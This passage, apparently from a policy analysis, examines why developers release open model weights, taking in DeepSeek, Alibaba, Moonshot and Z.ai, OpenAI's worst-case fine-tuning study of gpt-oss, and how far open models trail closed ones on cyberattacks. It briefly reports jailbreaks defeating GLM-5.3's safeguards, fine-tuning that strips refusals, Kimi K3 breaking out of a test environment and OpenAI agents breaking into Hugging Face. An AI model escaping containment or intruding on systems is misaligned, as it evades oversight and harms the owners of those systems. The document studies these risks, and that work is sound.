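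The four best-known Chinese companies that release model weights are quite different businesses. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, runs it much like a research laboratory. Alibaba is a large e-commerce and cloud-computing company that makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), which makes GLM, are AI start-ups.

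| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek | V2 | open |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek | R1 | open, MIT licence |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | V4 | open, MIT licence |
| April 2026 | Alibaba | its third proprietary model | closed |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | open, but larger hosting businesses need a separate agreement |
| August 2026 | Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | open |
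| By October 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8 | open |
| By November 2026 | Alibaba | latest flagship Qwen | closed |

### Chips, customers and prices

Some commercial reasons to publish weights apply to Chinese developers but mostly not to American ones. One is a shortage of chips, because the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones to China. A developer that doesn't have enough computers to serve the whole world loses fewer sales when other companies host its model. Liang said in 2024 that the chip bans were a problem for DeepSeek and that money never had been. According to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*, in 2026 he still called computing power the biggest constraint.

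Releasing weights also helps Chinese developers reach foreign customers. An American bank may refuse to send its data to a server in China, but it can run downloaded weights on its own machines. In *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI* (April 2026), Thorbecke reported an estimate by a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that, among companies that pitched to the firm and used open-source AI, about 80% used Chinese models. Thorbecke adds that publishing a model brings prestige and helps smaller laboratories win attention, though it does not cover the cost of training.

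Prices for AI models in China are also very low. When DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024, running it cost one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the cost of running OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba soon cut their own prices. A closed model earns less in such a market, so a developer gives up less by publishing the weights.

These circumstances raise I, the private interest in release, for Chinese developers as a group, so their releases are weaker evidence of optimism. In the earlier example, where risk estimates supplied a quarter of the variance, if every Chinese developer had one extra unit of private interest, their average net judgement, S, would rise from −1 to 0 and half of them would release. Only 67% of the releasers would be more optimistic than the average Chinese developer, down from 80%, and the releasers' average optimism would fall from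 0.38 to 0.20. There would be more releases, and possibly more harm, but misjudgement would explain less of it.

### Liang Wenfeng on openness

Liang gave his first public interview in May 2023, published in translation as 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023). He explained that High-Flyer had set up DeepSeek as a separate company because its language models were not directly connected to finance. According to BestHub's *60 Thoughts of DeepSeek Founder Liang Wenfeng*, a later collection of his remarks, he has also called for wide access to large models to reduce monopolies. This resembles Zuckerberg's argument about concentrated power, but the source is a second-hand summary, and Liang says much less about power in his longer interviews.

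Liang explained his views on openness more fully in a July 2024 interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. Asked how a company could protect itself if it gave its innovations away, he replied that secrecy gives only temporary protection, since even OpenAI's closed approach could not stop others from catching up. DeepSeek's lasting advantage, he said, was its team, which would go on learning. He said the company lost nothing by publishing papers and models, and that engineers felt a great sense of accomplishment when others followed their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one", and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect and made the company attractive.

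Respect and recruits are private interests in the sense used here, even if Liang thinks of them as culture. But he also appealed to something like a scientific norm. He said Chinese companies had relied for thirty years on technology that others had invented, and that as China grew richer it should contribute instead of free-riding. This reason for sharing research would apply even if nobody admired DeepSeek for it.

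Liang did not weigh these benefits against possible harm, and the interviewer did not ask him to. When the interviewer pointed out that OpenAI and Mistral had moved from open to closed models, he answered, "We will not change to closed source." Unlike Zuckerberg and EleutherAI, he made no exception for models that might be too dangerous to publish. He expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within his lifetime, perhaps in as little as two years, so he can't have assumed that DeepSeek's models would stay weak. Either he expected little harm from very capable open models or he had not considered the question, at least in public.

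### The leaked investor meeting

In July 2026 a purported transcript of a four-hour meeting between Liang and investors on 20 May circulated in China. Huxiu (2026), a Chinese news site that published it, warned that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it and that Huxiu had not checked it against the recording. Speech-recognition software had produced the text and an AI system had tidied it, without marking who was speaking.

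The document is probably genuine in outline. Two days after the supposed date of the meeting, TMTPost's *DeepSeek Founder Prioritizes AGI Rather Than Profits* (2026) reported that Liang had told investors he would put open-source AGI research before commercialisation. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Liang was reportedly so angry about the leak that he paused a new funding round. The exact wording is less reliable. For example, in iFeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), a selection of the remarks, one heading has Liang promising to open DeepSeek's strongest model, but the remark below it says only that DeepSeek will "probably" do so, a much weaker commitment than his 2024 promise.

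In the transcript, Liang gives a moral reason and a commercial reason for openness. He says DeepSeek's people want to do something useful for humanity out of goodwill, and that this vision itself requires open source. The commercial reason depends on how large the AI industry will become. A software company with a market worth a few billion dollars a year may destroy most of that market by publishing its product. But Liang thinks AI may eventually account for a tenth of GDP, which is too much for any company to keep for itself. A company that tried would meet so much resistance that it would fail, whereas one that shared could become very rich on a small part of the total.

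Liang also explains why openness costs DeepSeek little. The company prices access to its hosted models so that the income pays for the hardware in about ten months. He says that few competitors can run the models so cheaply, and he is less worried that rivals will host them than that they will do it badly. According to iFeng, he says that openness does not affect a company content with sixfold profits but would affect one that wanted hundredfold profits. In another collection of the remarks, published by the Chinese outlet elsewhere, he calls openness a "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size, since smaller companies lack the resources for it and larger ones are hard to organise.

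Liang was talking to investors, so he had an incentive to say that openness was good for business, and less incentive to say that DeepSeek was deliberately charging too little. He said that doubling the price would nearly double revenue, because customers would use almost as much, and that staff cheered when he cut the price of one model by three quarters. If this is accurate, DeepSeek has given up a lot of money, but it did so through low prices, which a company with closed models could also offer. It has given less evidence that it would keep publishing weights at a loss, which is the third test.

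That test may become harder now that DeepSeek has outside investors. It used to rely on Liang's own wealth, but in 2026 it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). According to Sinocism (2026), Liang contributed 20 billion yuan himself, Tencent 10 billion and a national AI investment fund 1 billion. The Information (2026) reports that DeepSeek is considering a stock-market listing in Shanghai. In The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang tells investors that DeepSeek is "at bottom" a company that has to think about survival, and that in the worst case it could live by selling access to its models. If shareholders came to expect the hundredfold profits that Liang says he doesn't want, then by his own reasoning openness would start to cost DeepSeek money.

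ChinaTalk notes that the dangers of AGI never came up in the four hours. Investors don't usually ask about them, but Liang talked at length about systems that could do everything people can do and then develop their own successors. He expected this to happen gradually. If he had thought that such systems might escape human control, he would have had good reason to say so, since he probably intended to publish the weights of the strongest one.

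### DeepSeek's published safety evaluation

DeepSeek has said more about risk in its scientific papers. The R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, came with a safety evaluation. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that people could trick R1 into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable. They also acknowledged that anyone with the weights could remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said that adding DeepSeek's risk control system raised it.

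DeepSeek was honest about this weakness and had nothing obvious to gain from saying that fine-tuning could defeat its safeguards. But the higher rating applied only when people used the risk control system, which those who download the weights can leave out. The evaluation also mostly measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers and did not estimate the model's marginal risk. The paper appeared eight months after DeepSeek published the weights, too late for outsiders to object before the release.

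DeepSeek published V4 in April 2026, while Alibaba was closing some of its models. In Mistral's later tests, V4-Pro refused far fewer malicious cyber requests than Kimi K3. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. DeepSeek continued to seek permission to publish models that month, so there is no sign so far that evidence of misuse has led it to withhold one. DeepSeek may expect little harm, may accept the harm for the sake of openness, or may not have tried to estimate it.

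DeepSeek does better on the fourth test, consistency with the value it cites. The MIT licence lets anyone, including DeepSeek's competitors, use, change and sell the models. Liang says in the transcript that DeepSeek uses the public weights in its own service rather than keeping a better version for itself. These choices are consistent with wanting other people to build on the work. However, Hall notes that Chinese developers usually withhold their training data and code, which limits how far other scientists can reproduce the results.

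### Beijing's approval and its limits

The Chinese government has supported open models, partly to spread AI through the economy and partly to weaken the position of American companies that spend heavily on closed ones. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi next demanded that AI be secure and controllable. Chinese regulation of generative AI also requires the state to give development and security equal weight. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

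The Chinese government had already begun to discuss limits. The News International's *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models* summarises a July Reuters report that the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to their best models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* argued that the government already had the power to stop open releases and had not used it, which suggested that officials were not worried enough about the security risks to do so.

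In October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models. The draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets, and could restrict overseas deployment of models that officials consider "world-leading". *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, then completed a registration process for publishing models openly and licensing them abroad. A social media account affiliated with state television said that foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs.

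This exemption makes equal sense whether the aim is to prevent misuse, because a developer can watch what its customers do with a hosted model, or to keep valuable technology in China while selling access to it. An analyst quoted by Ding and Anderson thinks Beijing sees the cyber capabilities of its models as strategic assets. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a signal that the government could cut off open releases, not as a decision to do so.

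Requiring state approval could reduce the curse considerably, for the same reason a second approval inside a company could. With four developers, a regulator that shared their goal and made independent errors of the same size would cut the chance of a wrongful release from 49.9% to 7.9% (0.499 times 0.159). But a government that mainly wants to protect its own networks and its lead in technology has a different goal. It might approve a model dangerous only to other countries, or block a harmless one as too valuable to share.

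### Alibaba's closed flagships

Alibaba has both published and withheld far more widely used models than the other three. Thorbecke reported in April 2026 that Qwen accounted for more than half of open-model downloads worldwide. That month Alibaba released its third proprietary model, and by November it had also withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen.

The closures of early 2026 are unlikely to have been about safety. Transpacifica notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai all published models soon afterwards, which suggests that Alibaba was following company strategy, not a government order. The risk had also not changed for Alibaba alone, since its competitors' models were about as capable. Thorbecke attributes the closures to the cost of training and running AI. Unlike a small laboratory, Alibaba no longer needs open weights to get developers' attention, and it can sell its best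 model through its cloud business. Open versions of its other models can still bring in customers for that business.

The November closure is harder to interpret. It came after the draft export controls, and the new Qwen also had weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones, according to Ding and Anderson. Alibaba may have concluded that an open version would be dangerous. It may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the ministry, or to charge for the model, as it had done in the spring. Because Alibaba had begun closing its best models before the danger became prominent, the latest closure is weak evidence that its estimate of harm had risen.

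Alibaba does poorly on the third test because, despite its commitment to openness, it closed its best models once they became worth selling. The same happened at Meta and at Mistral in 2024. An optimist would have had no safety reason to close those models, and a principled dissenter would have been reluctant to, so private interest fits Alibaba's record best. Alibaba also made the new Qwen less useful to attackers, which is better evidence of caution than closing its models, because a closed model can be profitable without weaker cyber abilities.

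### Moonshot AI and Z.ai

Start-ups such as Moonshot AI and Z.ai have more to gain from attention. In March 2026 Cursor, an American coding company that investors had valued at $29.3 billion, revealed that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This gave Moonshot publicity that a little-known company could hardly buy. The licence for the later Kimi K3 restricts larger hosting businesses, as Meta's does, which suggests that Moonshot also wants income from its open models.

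Moonshot seems to have become more careful during 2026. Kimi K3 refused most of the malicious requests in Mistral's tests, but researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that it could break out of a test environment and said it lacked cybersecurity controls. Moonshot then reduced the offensive cyber abilities of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Under the second test, a developer whose estimate of harm had risen would be expected to respond this way. But the draft export ban came between the Institute's findings and this reduction, and it would have given Moonshot a reason to make the same change even if its estimate had stayed the same.

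Reducing an open model's ability to do something harmful is more useful than teaching it to refuse, because an attacker then has to train the model to restore that ability. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data was a good but imperfect compromise between cost and effectiveness. It also hampers defenders, who need to understand attacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open model.

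Z.ai has said the most about frontier risk. Under its old name, it signed the same Seoul commitments as Mistral in 2024, and it later wrote the risk-management framework for open-weight models with Concordia AI. Its work on the framework suggests that it doesn't consider open models obviously harmless, though it may have wanted to look responsible or influence future rules.

Before Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. Security researchers similarly tell a system's owner about a flaw privately before they tell the public. Such warnings give defenders a head start, and so may lower the marginal risk of a release. But they can help only with flaws found in the reviews, and only if the owners repair them before attackers start to use the model. Attackers can keep using the model to look for new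 flaws for as long as the weights exist.

Z.ai must have seen some danger in its model, because it alerted other organisations to vulnerabilities that attackers might exploit before releasing it. It may have thought the warnings would reduce the danger enough, or it may have had strong reasons to publish anyway. Z.ai deserves less credit for acting on its own initiative, because it had been in talks with the Ministry of Commerce the month before.

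In Huxiu's version of the transcript, Liang says that Z.ai's openness feels "forced" and does not reflect what the company really wants, whereas DeepSeek's does. Z.ai certainly has commercial reasons to publish, but Liang is a competitor flattering his own company, so his opinion is weak evidence. The wording is also uncertain, because in iFeng's version he says that Z.ai's openness feels "chased", which differs from "forced" by one character in Chinese.

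### Silence about risk

Yao Shunyu, chief AI scientist at Tencent, which is not one of these four companies, has made one of the clearest statements about danger by a leader of a Chinese AI laboratory. He said in November 2026 that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do real harm. Tencent had just removed some cyber functions from its model Hy4. His remark shows that a Chinese developer can talk publicly about serious risk, but it does not show what the others think.

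It is tempting to treat a developer's silence about risk as a sign that it expects little harm. This would be a mistake if developers who expect a lot of harm tend to keep quiet too. Suppose that half of all developers have a low estimate, and that 80% of these say nothing about it while 20% state it publicly. Of the developers with a high estimate, suppose that 60% say nothing, 35% state it, and 5% publicly claim that the risk is low. The chance that a silent developer has a low estimate is then

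0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) = 57%

which is hardly better than the 50% one would have guessed beforehand. The chance for a developer that publicly calls the risk low is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 80%. The figures are invented, but the difference between the two results should be large whenever silence is common on both sides.

There are good reasons to think that Chinese developers often keep quiet about risks they recognize. If a developer announced that its model could help people attack infrastructure, the government might ban the model, and the developer's lawyers and investors would probably advise against saying so. A developer may also have run tests without publishing them. Liang's silence about fears of AI is therefore much weaker evidence of optimism than LeCun's and Mensch's open dismissal of them. The best evidence about Liang is his 2024 promise never to close DeepSeek's models, together with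 his belief that AGI was near. This suggests that he thought the risk of harm was low, but someone who had never thought hard about misuse could have said the same things.

That last possibility doesn't quite fit the basic model of the curse, in which every agent estimates the value of the initiative before acting. A developer that doesn't estimate the harm acts as though it were zero. If the true harm is large, the developer will release for the same reason an extreme optimist would, but it may be easier to persuade because it has no considered opinion to defend. Leahy was in a similar position with GPT-2 when Shlegeris pointed out a consequence that Leahy had left out.

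Readers who don't know Chinese also have to rely on translations, which usually convey a speaker's argument but can obscure the meaning of single words. UTS's *What does the man behind DeepSeek want?* quotes Liang as saying in 2024 that "we don't lose anything" by open-sourcing code and publishing papers. ChinaTalk has him saying that it costs nothing, which makes the same point. In the transcript, Liang repeatedly praises restraint, by which he means holding back from profit, and he counts publishing the weights as an example. An English reader who follows AI safety might think he means holding back dangerous models. The Chinese word for "security" in Xi's speech also means "safety", so readers can't tell from the translation alone whether Xi was worried about accidents with AI, threats to the state or both.

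## OpenAI's gpt-oss, a release preceded by a published risk estimate

Chinese developers have mostly said little about how dangerous their models might be, but OpenAI published a study of the worst that people could do with gpt-oss, two models whose weights it released in August 2025. OpenAI had kept the weights of its language models private since GPT-2, partly for safety reasons, and it used the study to justify the change.

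### The change of policy

On 31 January 2025, soon after DeepSeek published R1, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about releasing model weights. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not all his colleagues agreed and it was not the company's highest priority (quoted in Willison, 2025).

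He didn't say whether he had come to expect less harm from release or to value openness more. Industry insiders who spoke to Fortune (2025) suggested commercial reasons. Business customers wanted models they could inspect and adapt, and OpenAI found it harder to justify staying closed as its lead shrank. Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced that lead.

Altman announced an open-weight model in March, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. OpenAI planned to release it by the end of June, but Altman postponed it until later in the summer. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reports that he attributed the delay to "unexpected and quite amazing" research progress. In July he postponed the model again, this time indefinitely, for safety reasons. Analytics Insight quotes his explanation that "once weights are released, they can't be recalled".

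The safety delay lasted less than a month. On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives several reasons for the release. Organisations could run the models on their own machines, and those in poorer countries could better afford them. Researchers could study the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI had deliberately not trained to look acceptable. Open models made in the United States would help to expand "democratic AI rails", which presumably means the world would rely less on Chinese models.

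OpenAI doesn't look like a principled dissenter, because none of these reasons involves admitting a serious harm and accepting it for the sake of openness. It also gave up less than the free licence suggests, since it kept its stronger models and its training data private and told developers who wanted image input or built-in tools to keep paying for the hosted models. Still, Goldman (2025) quotes a description of the released model as the result of billions of dollars of research, and the larger version nearly matched o4-mini, which OpenAI sold access to. OpenAI plausibly wanted to open some model out of private interest, and it felt able to open this one because it estimated the risk to be low.

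### The worst-case study

Developers had usually tested open models by counting how often they refused requests, a behavior that retraining can remove. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's researchers instead made gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could. They produced one version for biology and another for cybersecurity, and released neither. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch.

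They wanted to know whether such an attacker could bring the model up to "High", a danger level defined in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The researchers compared their versions with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. They also used three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, to test whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open models.

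| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-to-find biological knowledge | 1 point higher | similar to Kimi K2 | below their consensus score of 80% |
| Long questions on biological threats | lower | within noise of all three | above about 20% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | lower | slightly above DeepSeek | below 54% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | lower | significantly above all three | below 36.4% |
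| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | similar on average | 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek | no overall figure |
| Professional hacking challenges | lower | not compared | no human baseline |
| Attacks on simulated networks | both 0% without hints | not compared | no human baseline |

The researchers used a near-final version of gpt-oss. When OpenAI tested the release version for its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), o3 also scored higher on the first test.

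In cybersecurity, extra training barely helped. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't. The researchers compared these results only with o3, because even the best released models were well below High. Their case in cybersecurity is therefore that the model was weak, and they measured what it would add to other open models only in biology.

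OpenAI found that on most tests at least one open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. It concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

The researchers did not retrain the Chinese models in the same way as gpt-oss, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. They may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, since their training sets were small and their tools simple. They could not rely much on OpenAI's removal of hazardous biological text from the training data, because gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way.

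### The outside review

Before the release, OpenAI showed a draft of the study to three outside reviewers: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Everyone else saw the study only once the weights were public. OpenAI still did more than some other developers had. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released Llama 4 that year with no public assessment against its own safety framework.

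The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked as urgent. For example, it added training data on faulty lab protocols and built the test that uses unpublished protocols. One recommendation it rejected was to stop using the test that uses published protocols, which a reviewer thought covered real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI replied that this test measured something its other tests did not.

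METR (2025) explains that o3 was close to the High threshold and had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but the one on published protocols. Without that test, the argument that o3 and gpt-oss were below High would have rested mainly on the new test, where both models also fell short of experts.

METR's main criticism was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI first answered that it decides holistically, considering test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they cannot check how far either model was from High.

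METR's approval was also limited in scope. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether publishing the weights was a good idea. The approval also did not cover attackers with more resources than the study assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for its own work and then publishes the result, giving people with far less money access to the improved version. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had it remove a comparison between the draft and published versions of the study, saying that drafts are confidential. METR says that the review of its text did not change its conclusions.

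### How one release makes the next look safer

OpenAI's researchers at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, which the retrained gpt-oss generally beat. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during testing, and when the researchers added them to the comparison, gpt-oss no longer stood out in biology. The measured marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell because other developers had released more capable models. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have withheld gpt-oss without those releases, since its lead over DeepSeek was only a few points.

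An invented example shows where this can lead. Suppose that a single score measures how much a model would help an attacker, that the best open model scores 50, and that a novice could carry out a serious attack with a model that scores 70 or more. Suppose also that every developer publishes a model only if it scores at most 4 points above the best open model.

| Release | Score | Above the best open model | Above the original 50 |
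|---|---|---|---|
| First | 54 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 58 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 62 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 66 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 70 | 4 | 20 |

All five developers measure correctly and keep to the rule, but together they put a dangerous model online. If the original score is b and the later ones are x₁, x₂ and so on up to xₙ, the steps add up to the whole rise:

(x₁ − b) + (x₂ − x₁) + … + (xₙ − xₙ₋₁) = xₙ − b

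Limiting each step therefore does not limit the total. The developer that publishes the fifth model also gets no warning from its own measurement, because its step is the same size as the others even though it does far more harm.

Now suppose another developer has had a model scoring 60 from the beginning. At first it would withhold the model, which is 10 points above the best open one. After the second release, the gap is only 2 points, so it can publish the same model under the same rule.

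This makes the unilateralist's curse worse than in the basic model, where one developer's mistake doesn't affect the others' decisions. If the most optimistic developer starts by wrongly publishing a model that scores 70, every developer with a weaker model can then say, perhaps truthfully, that its own would add almost no risk. Given that first release, the later ones may not be mistakes. A cautious developer that measures marginal risk this way ends up releasing models too, though weaker ones than the least cautious developer has already released. As with Mistral's Large 4, the release of gpt-oss is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was unusually optimistic.

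### When the argument fails

The argument is sound for a single decision if people can already download a model that is just as useful to an attacker. Similar test scores don't establish that two models are equally useful. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they treated scores as all that mattered, although models also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain and in how often they make things up. OpenAI advertised gpt-oss for its efficiency. The larger model runs on a single processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. If a model matches an existing one but runs on cheaper hardware, more people can use the same ability.

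Some of the tests also had margins of error several points wide, so a developer in the example could honestly describe a gain of 4 points as no clear advance. Five such reports in a row would hide a rise of 20 points.

The baseline can also change. OpenAI's researchers treated o3 as a rough guide to what people could already get from closed models, because attackers can sometimes trick a hosted model into helping them. But OpenAI can improve o3's safeguards or withdraw it. An open model of equal ability adds little risk on the day of its release and may add much more later, once o3 is better protected or gone.

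Finally, a release can do harm by leading to other releases. The developer whose model scores 60 publishes only because two others published first. Those two therefore bear some responsibility for any harm that model does, but neither would have counted that harm in its own estimate.

OpenAI's researchers saw part of this problem. They warned that a series of releases could push open models up to High without any clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, a firm rule against publishing any model that scores 70 or more would stop the series at 66. OpenAI considered both kinds of risk when it decided to release gpt-oss, which it judged to be below High and close to existing models. This makes METR's criticism more serious, because an absolute limit is the main safeguard against a long series of small steps, and outsiders can't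 tell whether OpenAI is keeping to a limit it hasn't published.

Such a limit also applies only to the developers that adopt it. Once somebody else has published a model that scores 70, a developer that withholds its own gives up the benefits of release and may prevent very little harm.

The researchers expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need new safeguards to keep publishing weights safely. OpenAI has since released much more capable models, including GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra. Its release announcements from 22 September to 4 November 2026 describe none of them as open-weight. Six weeks of announcements don't show that OpenAI has given up on open models. As with Meta's Muse Wonder, safety and profit are both reasons to keep these models closed.

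## How the releasers' view of the risk compares with the evidence

OpenAI had tests to support its conclusion that gpt-oss would add little danger. Most other releasers have offered arguments instead of tests, and some have said almost nothing. To judge whether any of them is unusually optimistic, one has to know what outsiders have measured and what other experts believe. The measurements are now fairly good for cyberattacks but poor for almost every other risk.

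### How far open models trail closed ones

The most capable models have consistently been closed, and open models have matched them some months later. During those months, a closed developer can warn defenders and give them early access. Once an open model catches up, anyone can have the same capability without the developer monitoring how they use it.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated this lag for cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave 70 short tasks to two Chinese open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, and to closed American ones. Some tasks were suitable for a technically minded beginner, and others usually need a specialist with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older.

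AISI also tested the models in simulated computer networks, where they had to plan and carry out a long attack on their own. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to get through the main network. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for most of 2025.

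That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits V4-Pro. On the main network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best of its time. But a long attack cost about $85 with the closed models and $1.19 with V4-Pro at advertised prices, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with a closed model.

AISI's simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, so a model's success there doesn't show that it could break into a well-defended company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated their abilities.

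Other organisations have made similar estimates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. In October, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight models*. It also found that, on its general index of ability, the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

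| Source of estimate | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | long simulated attacks | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | cyber | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | best open models in 2026 | general | 4 months |

CAISI's and Epoch's estimates of the same model's lag differ by two or three months, presumably because they used different tests. A lag in months is also an awkward measure of danger, because models don't improve at a steady rate. AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in ability it had ever measured in April 2026, when two closed models appeared, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It warned in July that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would make the same jumps.

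Moonshot's Kimi K3, published later that month, did not. AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards turning a known flaw in Google's Chrome browser into a working attack. CAISI reports that Kimi K3 scored 32%, and The Decoder reports an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about four weeks after Kimi K3's, and GLM-5.3 did much better.

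### GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview

Anthropic called Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company gave it only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai had trained the model to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. In a post quoted by traeai, Z.ai wrote that these abilities would help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks". It therefore let chosen security partners try the model first and promised to publish the weights in two weeks. Z.ai published them on 25 August, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

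Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. He was praising a partner, since Concordia had written a risk-management framework with Z.ai. Z.ai also trained the model to refuse malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the weights themselves can leave those systems out.

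In September Anthropic published its own tests of GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques defeated the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulations but failed against protected versions of Claude. They conclude that the release significantly increased what malicious actors can do, and that defenders can benefit too.

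GLM-5.3's results were close to Mythos Preview's. GLM-5.3 produced a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time on a harder internal test and Mythos Preview 6%, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never succeeded.

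Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings. It sells closed models, competes with Z.ai and was campaigning for slower AI development. Tom's Hardware mentions that Anthropic was also preparing to go public. The article's stronger objections are that people already share open models with the refusals removed, so showing that this can be done to GLM-5.3 adds little, and that few people have enough computing power to run a model of that size at a useful speed.

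The objection about computing power is weaker for the smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that Anthropic's researchers used this version to turn publicly known flaws into a working attack. This took 20 minutes of their time and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

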